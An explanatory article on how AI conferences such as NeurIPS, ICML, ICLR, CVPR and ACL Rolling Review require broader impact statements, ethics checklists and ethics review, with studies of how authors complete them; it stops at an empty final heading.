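# Impact and ethics statement requirements at AI conferences after NeurIPS 2020

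## The NeurIPS 2020 requirement and its spread to other conferences

Several of the largest artificial intelligence conferences ask researchers to consider how their work could affect society. Some ask for a written section and others for a questionnaire, and several send papers that worry a reviewer to a second group with expertise in ethics. The best-known rule dates from February 2020, when the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, announced that every paper submitted that year must discuss its broader impact. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist after one year, while other conferences were still writing their first rules.

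### How a conference decides on a paper

Important results in AI appear mainly in conference proceedings, rather than in journals as in most sciences, and researchers build careers on having papers accepted at conferences. Some journals now rely on the conferences for an audience. NeurIPS (2026) added to its programme 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, so that more people would see them.

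A rule in a conference's call for papers reaches many people at once. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2021) reports more than 9,400 full submissions to NeurIPS in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40% a year. The rule applies to researchers at companies as well as universities. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) found at least one industry affiliation on 735 of the 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings.

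Authors upload an anonymous PDF before the submission deadline. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) set the deadline at 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September. The program chairs, who run the selection, can desk-reject a paper that breaks a submission rule, without judging its merit. The other papers go to reviewers, most of whom are researchers in the same field and may have submitted papers themselves. NeurIPS (2020) gave each reviewer about four to six papers. Reviewers score and comment on the papers, and the authors reply. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, then considers the reviews and replies and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check the recommendations before the program chairs decide. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs know who wrote a paper.

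Conference peer review exists to judge technical quality. Nobody at the conference sees a paper until the research is finished, and the conference picks reviewers for their expertise in subjects such as optimisation or computer vision, rarely for expertise in ethics.

### The rule of 2020

The idea behind the rule dates from 2018, when Brent Hecht and co-authors proposed that peer reviewers should expect a discussion of negative as well as positive consequences, according to Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs required submissions to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and told authors to cover both good and bad outcomes. They also reserved the right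 to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its methods, applications or data created or reinforced unfair bias, or had harm or injury as a primary purpose.

The requirement to include an impact statement was separate from the power to reject a paper for what its research did. In its guidance, NeurIPS (2020) told authors that it would not reject a submission solely because of its impact section, although reviewers had to check that the section was adequate. A very theoretical paper could state that the discussion was not applicable. For other papers, the guidance offered partial sentences to complete, one on positive effects and others on negative consequences and system failure. The section did not count toward the eight-page limit.

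Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat (2020) in February that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep review anonymous. But in its later guidance, the conference told authors to include the section in the version that reviewers read.

NeurIPS also recruited 22 ethics reviewers, who read flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. Of the thirteen such papers, the conference rejected four on ethical grounds, according to the organisers' account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). The chairs already had this power under the 2020 call, although Liu and colleagues date it to 2021.

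Researchers disagreed about the requirement from the first week. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained in VentureBeat that it would trivialise important issues. Joe Redmon, who helped create the object detection system YOLO and then gave up computer vision research over its possible dangers, supported the requirement, saying that virtually no facial recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, thought the speed with which companies turn papers into products was reason enough to make researchers stop and think.

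*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst et al., 2021) compares the NeurIPS requirement with older forms of oversight. An institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human participants, reviews a project before it begins but mainly considers direct effects on those participants. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation also ask early, and they ask about wider effects, but they word the question in a way that encourages applicants to describe benefits. NeurIPS was unusually broad in asking about both the benefits and harms of all but the most theoretical work, but it asked at the end of the research. This timing limits what the requirement can prevent, since an author who notices a serious risk while writing the impact section has already done the work and may already have posted it online, as NeurIPS permits preprints.

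Most statements were short. Ashurst and colleagues collected them from all 1,898 papers and found a mean length of 169 words. Around 10% of papers, and 25% of theory papers, opted out, typically by declaring the question not applicable. Authors also seemed readier to discuss benefits than harms, but the evidence is a count of synonyms for words such as "positive" and "negative", and a sentence denying any negative effect adds to the negative count. Length is also only a rough measure of effort. Some authors plainly took trouble over their statements; OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, for example, has one of more than 4,000 words. Ashurst and colleagues attributed much of the weakness to incentives, because authors had reason to play down harm and little reason to think hard about it. They declined to judge the rule's full potential from its first year, when guidance was thin and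 there were few examples to follow.

### The revision of 2021

The next program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, dropped the separate section. They had concluded from author survey responses and a workshop on the 2020 experiment that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to put the discussion. They wrote a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and built it into the paper template, hoping that authors would consider the questions while writing. Every submission had to include the checklist, with each question answered yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" was acceptable in some cases. The only question on societal impact was whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. They could do so anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine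 to make room.

The revision also introduced public ethics guidelines. The Computational Complexity blogger could not tell what criteria the 2020 chairs had used to reject four papers, and *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that no public guidelines had existed. A committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and legal scholars drafted the new ones. One part covers harm to society, such as injury, safety problems or environmental damage, and the other covers the conduct of research, above all the handling of data about people. NeurIPS (2022) followed with a provisional Code of Ethics, and NeurIPS (2023) published the code itself.

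Ethics review also expanded. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes a pool of 105 ethics reviewers. The chairs assigned them to every flagged paper, no longer only to those with good technical reviews. They wanted the process to educate authors, not police them.

Once the statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 and found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of them, or 32.9%. Their program looked for phrases such as "societal impact" and could have missed discussions worded differently, but they read a dozen of the papers it had passed over and found none. Token statements in 2020 don't explain the drop either. Ashurst and colleagues counted 361 statements of 60 words or fewer that year, but about four in five papers had a longer one. The requirement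 evidently led authors to write statements, but it is harder to tell from word counts how much thought they put into them.

NeurIPS has broadly kept the 2021 arrangement. Under its 2026 handbook, authors still need no section called "broader impacts" but should consider potential negative effects. In the 2026 template's checklist, they must state whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts; the 2021 question left out the positive ones. Anyone who answers "no" or "not applicable" must explain why. Under the guidance, what a paper needs to discuss depends on how directly the work could lead to harm. A paper that improves image generators may fairly mention deepfakes used for disinformation, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not. Another question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no"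 is generally not a ground for rejection, but a paper without the checklist faces desk rejection.

### Adoption elsewhere

From spring 2021, other organisers could copy either the compulsory statement NeurIPS introduced in 2020 or its 2021 checklist, with its guidelines and wider ethics review. Some had already started instead from the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

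The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, adopted the ACM code in March 2020, within weeks of the NeurIPS announcement. One of those conferences, EMNLP, applied the code to papers the same year. Ashurst and colleagues name EMNLP as a venue that had already introduced its own ethics statement requirement. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also has a code of ethics, last reviewed in August 2020. ICLR acknowledges the ACM code, several European and British codes of research conduct, and input from machine learning groups, but no NeurIPS text.

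The organisers of the 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, ran an ethics review with their own list of questions. Beygelzimer and colleagues name these questions among their models for the NeurIPS checklist, together with ACM guidance on reporting negative impacts. Some of what later conferences took from NeurIPS had therefore originated with ACL and ACM.

ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the reviewing service that ACL's main conferences share, had encouraged authors to consult separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility but required neither. *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a single compulsory Responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist. ARR describes it as "largely based on the NeurIPS 2021 paper checklist" and names two other sources, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility.

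The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) introduced rules at almost the same time, for its 2022 meeting, with papers due in November 2021. CVPR's *Author Guidelines* (2021) describes them as a first concerted attempt and says that many are "directly inspired by adjacent academic communities such as NeurIPS". It names no particular document, but the resemblance is close, and both the CVPR guidelines and the current NeurIPS checklist draw the same contrast between image generators and general training methods. CVPR encouraged a discussion of negative impact but did not require one, which is closer to NeurIPS's 2021 policy than to its 2020 one.

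The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose the earlier model and made an impact statement compulsory in 2024. In December 2020, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, passed on a report that ICML would add the NeurIPS requirement the following year. That report is hearsay and does not establish what ICML asked of authors between 2021 and 2023.

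The most recent of these texts is a code drafted in February 2026 by the organisers of ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) credits the ICLR code and, through it, the European code of research conduct and an adaptation of the ACM code. It does not list NeurIPS as a source. The documented influence of NeurIPS is clearest at ARR and CVPR, which both drew on its revised 2021 approach.

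The rules across these conferences combine a written statement in the paper, a checklist that authors complete, and an ethics review of papers that reviewers flag.

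## Written statements: compulsory, optional and ready-made

The conferences that followed NeurIPS differ most over the written statement. ICML requires one in every research paper but lets many authors copy ready-made text. ICLR and CVPR largely let authors decide whether to include one. The ACL conferences also made the section optional, though in 2021 they warned authors working on sensitive subjects not to leave it out.

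### ICML's compulsory statement

ICML based its 2023 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors to check whether they had discussed negative effects such as disinformation or loss of privacy. While recruiting reviewers for 2024, ICML announced a new ethics review committee to bring the conference closer to ICLR and NeurIPS. It also said that every submission would need an ethics statement, a requirement that NeurIPS had dropped.

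In its 2024 call for papers, ICML required "a statement of the potential broader impact" of the work. It took the wording almost unchanged from the 2020 NeurIPS call, but left out the instruction to cover both good and bad outcomes. The statement goes in its own section just before the references and does not count toward the eight-page limit.

ICML supplied a two-sentence statement that authors may copy word for word when the consequences of their work are those "well established when advancing the field of Machine Learning". The statement describes the paper as work meant to advance machine learning and adds that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to consider before using it whether something deserved more discussion, since the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for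 ethics review".

ICML kept the rule in 2025 but made the statement optional for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report new results. In May 2025 it also added a link to the writing tips that accompanied the NeurIPS 2020 rule. Submissions had closed in January, so only authors revising accepted papers could still use the tips. The 2026 rule is the same apart from small corrections to the wording. In the 2026 call, ICML warns that it will reject without review any paper that does not conform to its policies, but it sets no separate penalty for a missing impact statement.

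ICML adapted its *Research Ethics* page from the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The conference expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks from their methods, application or data, discuss them thoughtfully and explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce these risks where they can. Authors need not deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML used the same wording in 2025.

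Most of the page is examples. Authors who write about hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally analyse it, and those whose work is connected with weapons should discuss the risks of that use. Anyone who works with personal information should make reasonable efforts to keep individuals from being identifiable in the results. Authors are also responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies, and the page lists the practices that the act bans. Authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should acknowledge and address this in the impact statement, so the two standard sentences are not enough for the many papers on generative models that use such data.

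The exemption for speculative misuse plainly covers a general method of training neural networks, which NeurIPS also excuses. A voice generator is a general-purpose tool too, but its use for impersonation is easy to foresee, so its authors have no good claim to the exemption. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time, because once researchers have described a misuse in print, later authors working on the same methods will find it harder to call it unforeseeable. For example, Ball and Hackemann (2026), in a position paper at ICML, warn that people could deliberately misuse the methods developers use to align AI systems with intended behaviour, a danger they think grows as more people get their information from AI.

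### ICLR's code and its two statements

All ICLR authors must read the conference's Code of Ethics, follow it and acknowledge it when they submit. The code's eight general principles range from contributing to human well-being to honouring confidentiality. It defines harm as negative consequences of any kind, including those of well-meant actions. Researchers who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as possible, and those who build a system intended to cause harm must ensure the harm is ethically justified. To avoid harm, they should consult experts in the area of application and the communities the research is meant to serve. On privacy, they must go beyond what the law requires.

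These duties are demanding, but ICLR describes the code as a guide rather than a set of prescriptions, and expects authors to discuss the wider impacts of their work only "whenever necessary". ICLR initially planned to review the code every year, but the published version records no review since 2020.

ICLR's ethics statement is optional. In its guidelines for the 2027 conference, ICLR recommends a paragraph before the references if authors feel that their paper raises questions under the code. The statement may run to one page and does not count toward the page limit. Suitable topics include studies of human participants, the release of datasets, conflicts of interest and "potentially harmful insights". Authors who know of no ethical issue in their paper need not write anything. The weakness of this arrangement is that authors who have not noticed a problem are the least likely to write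 a statement, although reviewers can still raise a possible violation of the code.

For 2027, ICLR required a different statement, on how authors used AI. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose whether large language models helped with tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing proofs or interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for a second list of tasks, which includes drafting text and finding literature. The two lists are not always easy to tell apart, as "implement methods" is on the first and "create or edit software code" is on the second.

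ICLR also provides a model text for its statement on AI use. Unlike ICML's, it has blanks for the tasks for which authors did and did not use AI, and a place to explain how they checked the output, so even authors who copy the format have to provide some facts. But the statement covers how they did the research, and they can complete it without considering how the results might be used.

### CVPR's changing encouragement

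CVPR adapted its 2022 ethics guidelines from those of NeurIPS. It "strongly encouraged" authors to discuss potential negative effects on society, and ways to reduce them, in every submission. It asked them to be concrete and avoid excessive speculation. A paper could not be rejected for omitting the discussion, but reviewers and area chairs were to give credit for a serious attempt.

By 2024 the encouragement had become milder for most papers and firmer for a few. CVPR now "invited" authors to think about negative effects, and its guidelines no longer told reviewers to reward a discussion. But the guidelines now said that submissions should include a discussion if the work has significant potential negative impacts or if reviewers could perceive it that way. To apply the second condition, authors have to predict what will worry reviewers, which may be useful in itself. Under the guidelines,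 authors should also consider the different groups affected, especially vulnerable ones, and possible safeguards, such as restricting who can obtain a model.

CVPR's guidelines give authors more help than most in deciding what to write. An adversarial attack, which alters an input so that a system misreads it, could give malicious people an advantage, so a paper that presents one should also offer defences. If a harmful application is only incidental to the method, authors should replace it with a harmless one and still mention the possible misuse. CVPR's deliberately extreme example is a paper that replaces ethnicity classification with bird classification. If the contribution cannot be separated from the questionable use, as with a system that reconstructs a person's face from their speech, authors should ask whether the merits of the work outweigh the harm.

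CVPR also published "suggested practices" for 2025, mainly about code, data and the limitations of methods. They mention negative impact only in the questions and answers at the end, where CVPR assures authors that it does not automatically reject papers for having a negative impact and encourages them to discuss it. For 2026, CVPR kept its 2024 approach, including the invitation to think and the firmer sentence about significant impacts. ECCV, the European computer vision conference, traces its 2026 guidelines to CVPR's and, through them, to those of NeurIPS.

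CVPR's page limit is a practical obstacle to discussing harm. The conference rejects papers longer than eight pages, excluding references, without review, so a discussion of harm in the main paper leaves less room for experiments, which reviewers are certain to judge. ICML and ICLR don't count impact or ethics statements toward their page limits.

### The optional section at ACL venues

The organisers of NAACL 2021 gave authors extra space to discuss ethics, after the eighth page of a long paper or the fourth of a short one. They told reviewers that this section was not required, but that papers on sensitive data or sensitive tasks "that do not discuss these issues will not be accepted". Authors working with such data or tasks therefore had to discuss the issues, although they could presumably do so elsewhere in the paper.

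ACL's main conference, held two months later, had a milder rule. Its call for papers, quoted in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2022), warned that such papers might receive a conditional acceptance, which takes effect only after the authors make specified changes. Neither conference could apply its rule unless a reviewer noticed that the data or task was sensitive.

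| Conference | Written statement | Space | If authors leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Compulsory, with a ready-made text for usual cases | Before the references, outside the page limit | General warning of rejection without review |
| ICLR 2027 | Ethics statement recommended; AI use statement compulsory | Both outside the page limit; ethics statement at most one page | No stated penalty for a missing ethics statement |
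| CVPR 2026 | Expected where negative impacts are significant | Within the eight pages | No stated penalty |
| NAACL 2021 | Optional, but discussion needed for sensitive data or tasks | Extra space after the main pages | No acceptance for papers on sensitive data or tasks |
| ACL 2021 | Optional, with a warning for sensitive data or tasks | Extra space after the eighth page | Possible conditional acceptance for papers on sensitive data or tasks |

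### What authors write

Benotti and Blackburn searched the 572 long papers accepted at ACL 2021 for headings such as "Ethical Considerations" and "Broader impact statement". They found them in 90 papers, or 15.7%. A year later the figure was 141 of 604, or 23.3%. Not all of the 2021 sections were written unprompted. Of the 90 papers, 48 had been through ethics review, and reviewers usually made publication depend on a section that dealt with their concerns. The other 42, about 7% of the accepted long papers, had a section but no ethics review. Some of the 48 reviewed papers probably had a section before reviewers asked for one, so the unprompted share is between 7% and 16%.

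Benotti and Blackburn then read all 90 sections and noted which topics each one mentioned, without grading the quality. Of the sections, 74% mentioned benefits, 52% mentioned potential harms and 23% mentioned harms that would fall mainly on vulnerable groups. A fifth covered none of these topics. Most of those said only that the work carried no risk, that the authors had paid crowdworkers fairly or that a review board had approved the study. The two researchers call such sections disclaimers.

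Papers that had been through ethics review were more likely than other papers to discuss harms (69% against 43%), and their sections were longer (46 lines on average against 26). Benotti and Blackburn take this as a sign that ethics review may help authors think harder, and they doubt that forcing everyone to write a section would be useful. However, review may not have caused the difference, because reviewers presumably flagged the papers that had more harms to discuss.

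Some researchers were reluctant to write about ethics. Benotti and Blackburn had heard colleagues say that computer scientists know nothing about ethics, or that their own English was good enough for technical writing but not for an ethics section. When one person asked a supervisor about the section, the supervisor laughed.

A larger collection suggests that disclaimers remained common. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues extracted 1,580 ethics statements from ACL's online archive, 480 from 2022 and 1,100 from 2023. The number more than doubled partly because they searched more papers in the second year, but the share with a statement also rose, from about 14% to 23%. The 2022 share is lower than Benotti and Blackburn's, probably because the search covered far more than the main conference's long papers. An automatic search for headings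 will also miss some statements.

Two annotators sorted the statements by type, and a third settled disagreements. Disclaimers were the most common type, and over a third of the papers named no ethical issue. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Misinformation came up more often in 2023, which Karamolegkou and colleagues think may reflect the wider availability of language models.

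Karamolegkou and colleagues also surveyed 200 people about their worries over language technology. About a quarter of those who did not work in the field mentioned unemployment, compared with only ten of the 1,580 ethics statements. Part of the gap arises because survey respondents can consider the technology as a whole, while authors describe the effects of one paper, and hardly any single paper puts people out of work. Statements about individual papers are therefore likely to miss harms that build up across a field, even when authors are conscientious.

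Two music conferences allow a rough comparison between optional and compulsory statements, which these ACL figures do not. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, examined the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a music information conference that offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it, and eight of those statements did not discuss the ethical implications of the work. At NIME, a conference on new musical instruments that requires a statement, 49 of the 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph that closely followed the wording of the guidelines.

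Authors at NIME answered the questions in the conference's guidelines, which cover funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare but never mention effects on society. The result therefore looks more like empty compliance than it is. A compulsory rule seems to reliably produce text, with the instructions largely determining what the text is about. Barnett and colleagues still want music conferences to require a statement on its own page, and to publish good examples so that authors do not simply repeat the guidelines.

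### The dispute over ready-made text

Nobody seems to have published a count of the ICML papers that use the ready-made sentences, though the fixed wording would make them easy to count. From 2026, a count could also show whether review leads authors to replace the sentences, because ICML now publishes both the submitted and final versions of every accepted paper.

The obvious objection is that ready-made text makes it easy for authors not to think. Benotti and Blackburn raised a similar worry about ACL before ICML put such text in its official rules. They didn't object to a disclaimer itself, but feared that it would become a template that supervisors teach new PhD students along with the format of the abstract and acknowledgements.

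The condition for using the standard text is also loose, because a well-established consequence can still be serious. Deepfakes are a familiar result of better image generators, so someone presenting a new generator could conclude in good faith that the standard text applies. The Research Ethics page implies the opposite, because it calls for a discussion of direct risks, but authors will only see this if they read both pages.

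The ready-made text spares theorists from inventing consequences for their papers, which many had already declined to do at NeurIPS in 2020. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 participants filled in a much longer template for assessing the impact of their projects. One, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), found most questions in one part irrelevant because only a small group of fellow theorists could use the results. Eight of the 15 were neutral about using the template again or did not expect to, partly because of its length. If everyone had to write several paragraphs, readers would find a lot of speculation about remote uses and might start skipping the section.

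However, theory is not always a good excuse. Benotti and Blackburn quote a paper on transferring what a model learns in one language to others. Its authors admitted they could not explain why some languages benefited more. This is a real limitation for speakers of the languages that benefit less, and the authors needed only a sentence or two to point it out.

ICML argues that authors should take the statement seriously because it leaves a record. If a reviewer later flags the paper, the ethics reviewers will see that its authors judged nothing worth highlighting. This could make a careful author hesitate before copying the standard text, but the record matters only if someone flags the paper, and ICML names no consequence for using the text wrongly. The record also lacks detail, because authors who use the standard text acknowledge that their work has many potential consequences and say only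 that none needs mentioning. An ethics reviewer cannot tell whether they considered a particular misuse and dismissed it or never thought of it. ICML could fix much of this by adding a blank to its text, as ICLR did for AI use, where authors name the most serious risk they considered and briefly explain why they set it aside.

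## The Responsible NLP checklist and other author checklists

Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) must answer a question about risk in the Responsible NLP checklist, which is part of the submission form. Reviewers consider the checklist answers when they evaluate the paper. Adding a blank to ICML's standard text would make its authors answer a question about risk too.

### How the form works

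The checklist has 18 numbered questions in five parts. Part A applies to every paper and covers limitations (A1) and potential risks (A2). Each of the other parts opens with a question about whether it applies. Part B is for papers that used or created "scientific artifacts", such as code, datasets or models, and covers citations, licences, intended use, personal information and documentation. Part C is for papers with computational experiments and covers details such as model size, computing power and error bars. Part D concerns annotators and other human participants, including their instructions, pay and consent. Part E has one question, on whether the authors disclosed their use of AI assistants.

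ACL Rolling Review words most of the questions as "Did you discuss" or "Did you report", so a "yes" means that the paper contains the information. Authors must then name the section that contains it. Authors who answer "no" must give a reason or supply what is missing. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) reports that "not applicable" needs no explanation. NeurIPS requires a reason for that answer too.

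### The question on risks

Question A2 reads "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ARR's examples include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, technology that worsens the position of disadvantaged groups, and attacks on privacy or security. ARR also asks authors to consider whether their work benefits some people while harming others, and whether it gives some languages too much attention at the expense of others.

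ARR then asks authors to consider dual use, which it defines more broadly than most people do. Its definition includes harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that makes mistakes, and from deliberate or accidental misuse. Suppose researchers build a model that detects signs of depression in social media posts so that a support service can offer help. If the model works, the offer may reveal someone's condition to a relative who shares their phone. If it makes mistakes, it may miss people who need help, perhaps more often when they write in dialects that were rare in the training data. An employer could also misuse it to screen job applicants.

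ARR expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, but it encourages their authors to discuss risks if they see a path to one. Authors can explain how they intend others to use a system, describe safeguards or propose future research. ARR also suggests citing earlier work on ways to reduce risk, such as gated release, in which developers control who can obtain a model. It further suggests publishing defences along with attacks and monitoring misuse.

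### Acceptable and unacceptable answers

The researchers with the depression model could answer A2 with "Yes, Section 7" if Section 7 covers screening by employers, the model's errors, and who may obtain the model. "Yes, Limitations" would be unacceptable if that section only mentions the small dataset. They could also answer "No. We tested the method on invented posts and are not releasing a model." This meets ARR's rule because it gives a reason, although a reviewer could fairly object that others can build the model from the published method.

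ACL Rolling Review (ARR) does not reject papers for answering "no" to a checklist question if they give a proper justification, and it offers "We were unable to find the license for the dataset we used" as an example. However, it desk-rejects submissions that systematically omit section numbers or reasons for the questions relevant to their research. Since December 2024, ARR has also treated an inappropriately completed checklist as possible grounds for desk rejection. Its examples include misleading answers and ticking "yes" for questions that do not apply.

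These penalties encourage authors to be honest about what their papers leave out, but do little to address the risks themselves. An author who admits to not discussing a serious risk and gives a reason has complied. ARR also doesn't treat an incomplete checklist as grounds for ethics review.

### Sources and revisions

The program chairs of NAACL 2022 developed the checklist with Jesse Dodge, who had earlier helped write a reproducibility checklist for language processing. The chairs explained in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that organisers of previous conferences had wanted reviewers to flag ethical issues earlier and more consistently. Papers could not appear at NAACL without a completed checklist.

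The Responsible NLP checklist was broadly modelled on the NeurIPS 2021 checklist. Many of its questions on experiments came from a list that Dodge and his co-authors introduced in 2019, and much of its material on data came from *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* by Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021). They were concerned, among other things, about a loophole in which researchers obtain data for research only and then release it, or a model trained on it, under a licence that allows commercial use. Question B3 now covers this. They also wanted authors to publish their completed checklists as appendices. University ethics boards mainly review plans, so the reasoning behind a project seldom reaches later researchers who want to reuse its data. Rogers and her co-authors also cite a finding that under 0.8% of language processing studies published since 2006 had sought ethics board approval.

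ACL added a question about AI writing assistance to the Responsible NLP checklist in 2023. Authors filled in the checklist as a separate PDF until February 2024, when ARR moved it into the submission form. Anna Rogers, who had co-written the data checklist, updated the Responsible NLP checklist for the October 2024 round of submissions.

ACL published the checklists of accepted papers in 2023 to encourage authors to take them seriously. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences would attach the completed form to each accepted paper. ARR hoped that authors would think more carefully if they knew others could see their answers.

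### What a published checklist reveals

Publishing the completed checklist lets readers compare its answers with the paper. For example, Wu, Wahle and Mohammad (2025) answered "yes" to A2 in their *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a study of emotion and mentions of body parts, and pointed to their ethics statement, where readers can judge the discussion.

*Responsible NLP Checklist*, by Garg, Prasad and colleagues, is a completed form for a paper on evaluating AI-generated peer reviews. They marked A2, the question about risks, "not applicable" and left the explanation blank, as the form allows. But A2 applies to every submission, and the topic seems to carry risks, since a conference might use good scores to justify replacing human reviewers. They answered "no" to the questions on licences and intended use because all the artifacts were publicly available on GitHub and they had cited the authors.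 But public code can still come with conditions on its use. For seven other questions they cited the same three sections of the paper, which gives readers little help in finding the relevant passages.

Blank answers need more careful interpretation. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues answered only the question on limitations in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their survey of language technology for social good. Most of the blanks may mean that the questions did not apply, since a survey may involve no experiments or human participants. The blank at A2 is an omission, because that question applies to every paper. The paper itself may still address the question, since its title indicates that it discusses responsible deployment.

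Responsible NLP checklists are published only for accepted papers, and authors may revise a paper after completing the checklist. NeurIPS also publishes its checklists and asks authors to include theirs, with any revisions, in the final version of the paper.

### Lighter versions at ICML and CVPR

In its 2024 Paper Guidelines, ICML asked authors to check their papers against a list of questions about negative effects on society, consent, licences, crowdworkers' pay and the reporting of experiments, but it gave them no form to complete. It asked reviewers to consider the same guidelines. Not having a form saved authors time and avoided careless answers, but it left no record of whether an author had looked at the list.

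CVPR's 2022 submission form included questions, some of them adapted from the NeurIPS checklist. Question 3 concerned negative effects on society, and the accompanying guidelines listed seven kinds of harm to consider. The first was injury to living beings, with weapons as the example. ARR's examples for A2 do not mention weapons, so authors who rely on those examples could overlook military uses.

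### How far to trust the answers

The largest study of submitted answers, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), covers the older reproducibility checklist. It analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared the answers for accepted papers with a manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Authors appeared to report eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced. This is some evidence that a checklist can change what people write, but the 2018 figures came from researchers reading the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own. Reporting rates then changed little from one conference to the next.

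Some authors clearly rushed the checklist. Magnusson and colleagues found that 848 submissions, or 8.2%, gave the same answer to every question, usually "yes". At each conference, the acceptance rate for all-"yes" papers was 3 to 10 percentage points below average, so reviewers evidently did not take the answers at face value. Magnusson and colleagues also cite a NeurIPS 2019 audit that indicates how much authors overstate. Authors reported providing code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. A claim to have discussed risks is harder to check than a claim to have provided code, because it leaves more room for interpretation.

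Magnusson and colleagues had no data on the Responsible NLP checklist, but they recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. After EMNLP 2025 did so, Jinnath and Zhao collected 3,214 completed forms, 1,809 from the main conference and the rest from Findings, a companion publication for other accepted papers. Their main result is that 53% of main-conference authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

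That description is too strong, because the 53% includes every author who did not answer "yes" to A2. Only 223 of them, about 12% of all main-conference papers, answered "no". The others, roughly two in five of all authors, must have marked the question "not applicable" or left it blank. Some probably had a risk to discuss but avoided the effort, while others may have written foundational papers and interpreted ARR's allowance broadly. The form doesn't show which authors did which, because "not applicable" needs no explanation. ARR would at least collect their reasons if it copied the NeurIPS rule.

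The other 47% said they had discussed risks. That is about twice the share of long papers at ACL 2022 that had an ethics section, but a "yes" can refer to a single sentence anywhere in the paper. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited a limitations section that covered only technical matters. They did not measure how often this happened, so the share of papers with a real discussion of risk is unknown. They also had no forms from an earlier year, so they could not test whether publication made authors more careful.

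Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 "no" answers and classed 44.9% of the reasons as inadequate. They judged the reasons only by length, counting 213 that were empty and 721 that had ten words or fewer. ARR's model reason about the missing licence has twelve words and barely passes. The GitHub explanation from Garg and colleagues passes easily, although it does not address the terms of use. Empty reasons are more convincing evidence of neglect than short ones, and A2 had the highest rate of them, at 17.1% of its "no" answers.

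The study also found contradictions in 281 main-conference forms, or 15.5%, although its abstract gives a figure of 6%. In these forms, authors answered "no" to the opening question of a part but "yes" to a question under it, for example by denying that they used any artifacts and then claiming to have documented them. Jinnath and Zhao propose disabling questions that the opening answer rules out, which would be an easy fix. They also want a minimum word count for the reasons authors give, but that seems less useful because authors with nothing to say can pad their text.

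Software can now help authors with their answers. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that retrieves relevant passages from a paper and uses a language model to help complete the checklist. NeurIPS ran a trial of an AI checklist assistant in 2024. Authors submitted 234 papers to it, and the organisers concluded that it could help with scientific rigour but should not replace human review. The survey after use received only 78 responses, so the favourable opinions may come mostly from people who liked the tool. An assistant can catch a wrong section number, but if it also drafts the answer to A2, the question about risks, authors may think less about risk than if they wrote the answer themselves.

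### A proposed checklist for dual use

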